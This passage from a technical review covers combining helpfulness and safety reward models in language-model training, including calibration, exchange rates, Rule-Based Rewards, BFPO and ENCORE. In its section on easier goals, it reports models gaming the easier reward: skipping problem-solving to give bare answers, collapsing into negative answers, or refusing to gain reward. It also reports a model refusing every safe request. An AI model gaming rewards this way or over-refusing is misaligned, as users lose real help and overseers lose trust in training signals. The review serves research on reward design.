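A grid search over −10, −1, 0 and 5 set the threshold τ. The search adapts τ to a reward model's average offset, but it can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. In tests with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best setting won 75% of harmlessness and 52% of helpfulness comparisons against a plain sum of the rewards, excluding ties.

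Moving τ from 0 to 5 cut the helpfulness win rate on the validation data from 51% to 9%. This looks like strong evidence of how much the threshold matters, but the results were erratic when the slope below the threshold changed too:

| Slope below the threshold | Helpfulness wins with τ at 0 | Helpfulness wins with τ at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 62% | 55% |

The grid search also happened to include a control. With a slope of 1 and no flattening above the threshold, the transformation subtracts τ from every score, which doesn't change the model that ideal training would produce. Yet for nonzero values of τ, harmlessness win rates against the plain sum ranged from 48% to 68%, and helpfulness win rates from 50% to 65%, so differences of that size can come from training alone. The 75% for harmlessness is above this range, but the 52% for helpfulness is within it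 and so isn't evidence of a gain.

The table compares where each method places its bend or threshold.

| Method | The bend or threshold applies to | Offsets that differ between prompts | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid-centred | Score minus the reference's score | Cancel | Matters |
| PAR | Score minus the reference's score | Cancel | Matters |
| InfAlign and QRPO | Quantile among the starting model's responses | Cancel | No effect |
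| Utility-inspired | Raw score | Move responses along the curve | Matters |

### When one goal is much easier than the other

Training can still miss one of the goals even when the bend is well placed. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that combining rewards symmetrically can favour the easier one even when a response could earn both. In one experiment, language models got rewards for correct answers and for brief ones. Short, correct solutions existed, but the models learned to give a bare answer without solving the problem, and they got only 14% to 22% of problems right even with four attempts.

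The log-sigmoid sum is also symmetric once the references are subtracted. Raising a response's chance of beating the safety reference from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 to the reward, even if its chance of beating the helpfulness reference stays at 1%. The language model can easily make that gain by refusing. The curve is steeper for the quality that is failing, but this helps only if the model sometimes writes a response that does better on that quality.

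In these experiments, lowering the weight on the easier reward sometimes delayed the problem but did not reliably prevent it. One test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for correctness and a reward for negative answers. At every weight tried, the model ended up giving negative answers almost every time, and its correctness reward fell to 0.02 or 0.03. A method that treats correctness as the trusted reward kept the correctness reward at 0.31, the same as training on correctness alone.

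## Can human labels fix both the zero and the exchange rate?

A reference response gives a score a usable zero, but it doesn't determine how much helpfulness a developer should give up for a gain in safety. People can supply both the zero and this exchange rate, but they have to answer a different question for each. Labels on single responses, such as "unsafe", can set the zero by giving the score a meaning outside the model. The exchange rate has to come from judgments that weigh one quality against the other.

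### Turning a score into a probability

Calibration maps a score to a quantity that has meaning outside the model, such as the probability that people label a response unsafe. Suppose people label 100 responses at each of five cost scores. The table compares their labels with the probabilities from three ways of converting the cost score.

| Cost | Labelled unsafe | Raw cost read as log-odds | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
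|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| −1 | 12% | 27% | 6% | 10% |
| 0 | 8% | 50% | 19% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 73% | 44% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 88% | 73% | 80% |

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, fits a logistic curve:

P(unsafe) = σ(a × cost + b).

The developer chooses a and b to make the observed labels as likely as possible, which here gives a = 1.23 and b = −1.47. b corrects the zero and a corrects the unit, so the probabilities stay the same if the developer shifts or stretches all the costs and refits the curve. A developer who wants to flag any response with at least a 5% chance of an unsafe label would set the threshold at a cost of about −1.2.

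Isotonic regression fits a step function that never goes down as the cost rises. It starts from the observed shares and, wherever a share falls, pools it with the one before it and uses their average. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes this procedure, known as pool adjacent violators. In the example, it replaces both 12% and 8% with 10%. The result depends only on the order of the costs.

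Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can follow shapes that Platt scaling's logistic curve can't. At a cost of 0, Platt scaling predicts more than twice as many unsafe labels as people gave. But a step function also fits noise more easily. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression memorised its data when the scores took only a few distinct values, and it describes Platt scaling, which has two parameters, as the most robust default.

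Safe RLHF's label loss builds similar information into the cost model during training. A conformal cutoff uses the same labels to set a miss rate. An advantage of calibrating after training is that a developer can redo it without retraining the cost model.

Comparisons can't replace the labels. *WildReward* (2026) applies Platt scaling to the difference between two responses' scores to predict how often the higher-scoring response is better. It fits the scaling on half the data, and the predictions for the other half are off by 2.76 percentage points on average. This test checks the unit of the scores but not their zero.

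### Where one map fails

Like a conformal cutoff, one map can be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a reward score that means different things for coding and creative writing, and notes that a developer would need separate calibration data for each kind of prompt.

A developer can also give the map inputs besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which calibrates the scores of AI judges, also uses response length, because these judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) uses a score's rank and standardised value among the scores it will be combined with. Giving a cost model's map the same two inputs could reduce the effect of a prompt's offset, but a response's rank among dangerous alternatives still wouldn't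 show whether it was safe.

Like a conformal cutoff, the map also goes out of date as training changes the language model's responses. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that safety classifiers tend to be overconfident, their probabilities are badly wrong under adversarial attack, and their calibration is inconsistent across responses from different language models.

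Roitman recommends refitting on 50 to 200 new labelled examples and estimates that this typically closes 80% to 90% of the gap. That is too few examples for rare harms. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no unsafe responses, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. Refitting also can't correct the order of the scores. If training has taught the language model to write unsafe responses that get low costs, refitting can raise their estimated risk only by raising it for all low-cost responses, including the safe ones.

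### The same probability can mean a different loss

Suppose a developer has solved all these problems. The safety score is the probability of an unsafe label, and the helpfulness score is the probability of losing to a reference response. Response A has a 10% chance of losing to the reference and a 5% chance of being unsafe. Response B has a 5% chance of losing and a 10% chance of being unsafe. For each response, the two probabilities add up to 15%.

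A is much better if "unsafe" means a wrong drug dose and "losing" means a duller explanation. With the same probabilities, most people would choose B if "unsafe" means a mild insult and "losing" means code that doesn't run. Calibration expresses both scores in the same unit, but a 5% chance of one bad outcome isn't as bad as a 5% chance of a worse one.

If each bad outcome has a fixed loss, the expected loss is

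L₁ × P(loses to reference) + L₂ × P(unsafe),

and the ratio L₂ / L₁ is the exchange rate. No number of "unsafe" labels would reveal it, because the labellers never have to give anything up. The ratio also changes with the severity of the harm.

### Asking people to choose between the two goals

To find the exchange rate, a developer can ask people which of two responses is better overall, when one is more helpful and the other is safer. One way to use the answers is to fit

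P(A over B) = σ(w₁ × helpfulness difference + w₂ × safety difference).

Here w₂ / w₁ is the number of units of helpfulness that people would give up for one unit of safety.

The three responses from earlier were a harmful answer that scored 4 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, a safe partial answer that scored 2 and 1, and a refusal that scored −1 and 2. Suppose 73% of people prefer the safe answer to the harmful one, and 73% prefer it to the refusal. Both weights are then 0.5, so the exchange rate is 1. If 95% prefer the safe answer to the harmful one and the other figure stays at 73%, the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 1.1 for safety, so a unit of safety is worth about 1.6 units of helpfulness.

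This method doesn't need calibrated scores. The offsets cancel, and if the developer multiplies the safety scores by 4, their fitted weight falls to a quarter. If people are uniformly less consistent, both weights shrink and their ratio stays the same. So overall judgments are enough for a weighted sum. A threshold still needs labels on single responses, because overall judgments also show only differences.

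Dai and colleagues found that overall judgments are noisier than separate ones, but estimating two weights takes far less data than training a reward model on them. The more serious problem is that there may be no single exchange rate. If a one-unit difference in safety score separates two rude replies on one prompt and two sets of instructions for making a poison on another, the fitted rate is an average that suits neither prompt.

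### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI fits weights in a similar way but takes the overall ranking from a written policy. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and add a weighted sum of safety features:

total = helpfulness score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Most of the features are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The number of features ranges from 18 to 23, depending on whether the policy calls for compliance, a plain refusal or a gentler refusal for someone at risk of self-harm.

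To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generate four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. When the policy requires a refusal, these are a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with forbidden content. The policy's rules rank the four. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total for the worse response − total for the better response),

so it reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1.

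Suppose the helpfulness model gives the forbidden response 4 and the perfect refusal −1. The weighted safety features then have to score the refusal at least 6 points higher than the forbidden response. If the helpfulness scores were twice as large, that difference would have to be at least 11. Fitting the weights therefore accounts for the scale of the helpfulness scores, and adding a constant to all of those scores has no effect. A developer who changes the helpfulness model has to fit the weights again, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

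The ranking shows which response should score higher but not by how much, so the fit stops widening the gap once it is large enough. Mu and colleagues also penalise large weights, as strongly as they can without causing more ranking errors. The result is roughly the smallest correction that puts the responses in the right order, so it doesn't measure how much people value safety.

Whoever writes the policy makes the judgment behind the exchange rate. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on a policy. The researchers themselves labelled the responses for this method, only 518 in total. They marked whether statements about a response were true, not which response they preferred.

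Mu and colleagues compared the method with training on helpfulness data alone and with adding safety data from experienced annotators. Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them:

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
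| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it has its own exchange rate, close to one for one. If a developer adds the two error rates but counts each percentage point of unsafe responses as k points of wrongful refusals, Rule-Based Rewards have the lowest total for k between about 0.3 and 4.5. Above that, the model trained on human safety data is better. Many developers would put k above 4.5 for severe harms, so the table isn't enough to decide which model is preferable.

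The first version of the human-data model refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. Only a third of the safe prompts in that data came with a refusal marked as bad, so the data rewarded refusals three times as often as it penalised them. Mu and colleagues corrected this by hand. When a single reward model learns everything, the mix of training examples can set the exchange rate without anyone choosing it.

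They also tried setting weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for forbidden content, and tested these weights both as they were and multiplied by 10. Models trained with either version generally refused more safe requests than models trained with the fitted weights. The larger weights did make the model about as safe as the human-data model, and it wrongly refused far fewer requests than that model did. Multiplying by 10 doesn't change the policy's ranking of responses, only how much that ranking counts relative to the helpfulness score.

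OpenAI reports in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has "developed and applied" the method. It suits behaviour that a policy can break into simple statements, but Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to use for something like essay quality.

### A ranking chosen by the researchers

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combine the two goals before training, so they need no reward models. Their method, BFPO, uses pairs in which one response is more helpful and each response has a safety label. It trains the language model towards a target for how much it should favour the more helpful response, compared with the starting model. The target is proportional to

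1.5 × s₁ − 0.5 × s₂ − α,

where s₁ is 1 if the more helpful response is safe and 0 if it isn't, s₂ is the same for the less helpful response, and α is a constant, normally 0.5.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

If a prompt has one response of each kind, these targets amount to scores of 1.5 for a safe and helpful response, 1 for a safe but unhelpful one, 0.5 for an unsafe and unhelpful one, and 0 for an unsafe and helpful one. Making an unhelpful response safe therefore raises the score as much as making a safe response helpful. With α at 0, the scores would be 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and making a safe response helpful would raise the score twice as much as making an unhelpful response safe.

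Annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately and weren't asked how to trade one against the other. Zhang and colleagues chose the overall order and the constants, following the principle that safety comes first. BFPO's single ranking makes the exchange rate explicit, which is useful, but BFPO doesn't learn that rate from annotators.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 30,000 helpfulness examples and 30,000 safety examples, and compared BFPO with other methods:

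| Training | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2) | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 60.99 |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 76.66 |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 49.03 |
| IPO (a variant of DPO), both | 13.15 | 74.09 |
| Reinforcement learning on two scores | 10.83 | 61.71 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 77.16 |

Training with DPO on a plain mix of the two datasets made the model less safe than training on helpfulness alone. BFPO did best on harmlessness and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but its lead over IPO was much smaller than its lead over DPO.

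Setting α to 0 lowered BFPO's helpfulness to 12.76 and its harmlessness to 75.98. With α still at 0, drawing examples at random instead of in equal numbers from each dataset raised helpfulness to 15.59 and lowered harmlessness to 74.45. So the sampling changed the balance between the two goals at least as much as α did. As with OpenAI's first human-data model, the effective exchange rate depended on more than the stated one.

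### Several outputs on one rating scale

A developer can also train one network with several outputs, or heads, that each predict a rating for a different quality. If raters score every quality from 0 to 1, each output has a fixed zero and range. This avoids the arbitrary offsets of pairwise training, but a drop of 0.1 in privacy may still matter more or less than a drop of 0.1 in politeness.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, looked for weights that require no further training. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings, a measure of how evenly the ratings are spread over different values. Ratings with higher entropy predicted less accurately which response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84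 on Anthropic's data and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to

e^(−entropy / 2).

A rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. In an extended version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), this weighting reached 88.5% accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to choose the weights. Nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests in that part, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the other four, it rose by at most 2 points.

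Li and colleagues also prove that a rule with maximum entropy gets almost no weight when a developer learns the weights from preferences. But the proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate better responses higher, which maximum entropy doesn't imply. A rule could spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 and still rank every response correctly. The link between entropy and accuracy was therefore only observed in these ratings and may not hold for others.

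Entropy doesn't correct for the unit either. It depends on how often each rating occurs and not on the distance between ratings, so doubling one output's scores would leave its weight unchanged and double its influence on the total. Entropy does depend on the number of available ratings. A rule that uses two ratings equally often has an entropy of 0.69 and one that uses five equally often has 1.61, so the coarser rule gets about 1.6 times the weight whatever its accuracy. ENCORE works because all its outputs share one scale and one rater. Even then, its weights reflect how reliable a rule is, and a rule against helping with weapons could matter more than all the others but be hard to rate consistently.

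Outputs with different names can also measure much the same thing. ArmoRM is a public reward model with 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and harmlessness. In an informal 2026 analysis of its scores for 1,600 responses, the correlation was 0.84 between safety and harmlessness and 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness. A developer who wanted to treat helpfulness, safety and harmlessness equally might standardise the three outputs and add them with equal weights. The two safety outputs together would then vary 1.9 times as much as helpfulness, so safety would get almost double the weight.

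Fitting the weights to overall judgments would correct for this, because the fit depends on what the outputs predict together. The fit couldn't reliably determine how to divide the weight between two outputs that nearly always agree, but the total score would hardly depend on the division.

ArmoRM supplied both scores for the reinforcement learning run that BFPO beat. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these scores differed too little between good and bad responses for the language model to learn from them. If so, weighting the two scores better would not have fixed the problem.

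### DeepSeek-R1's two kinds of score

DeepSeek trained the two reward models for DeepSeek-R1 on different kinds of label, so it seems to have combined incompatible scores. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Only the safety model's scores have a natural zero.

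But the training method in *DeepSeek-R1* never adds the two scores, because each general query uses only one of the models. If that model's score were the whole reward, GRPO's standardisation would remove its offset and unit, so it wouldn't matter that the two models differ in these.

This arrangement makes the exchange rate all or nothing. A response to a safety query gets no reward for being helpful, as with Llama 2's tagged prompts. The person or program that sorts the queries determines which goal counts for each one.

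DeepSeek does mix score types when it adds the reward model's score to a reward for correct format and a reward for language consistency, which is the proportion of words in the intended language. That proportion has a fixed zero and a fixed unit, while the reward model's score may have neither. Suppose the language reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 within each query's group of responses. If the helpfulness scores for one query have a standard deviation of 2, the language reward varies 2.5% as much as they do. If the safety scores for another query have a standard deviation of 0.2, it varies 25% as much. Language consistency would then count ten times as much, relative to the main goal, on the safety query as on the helpfulness query.
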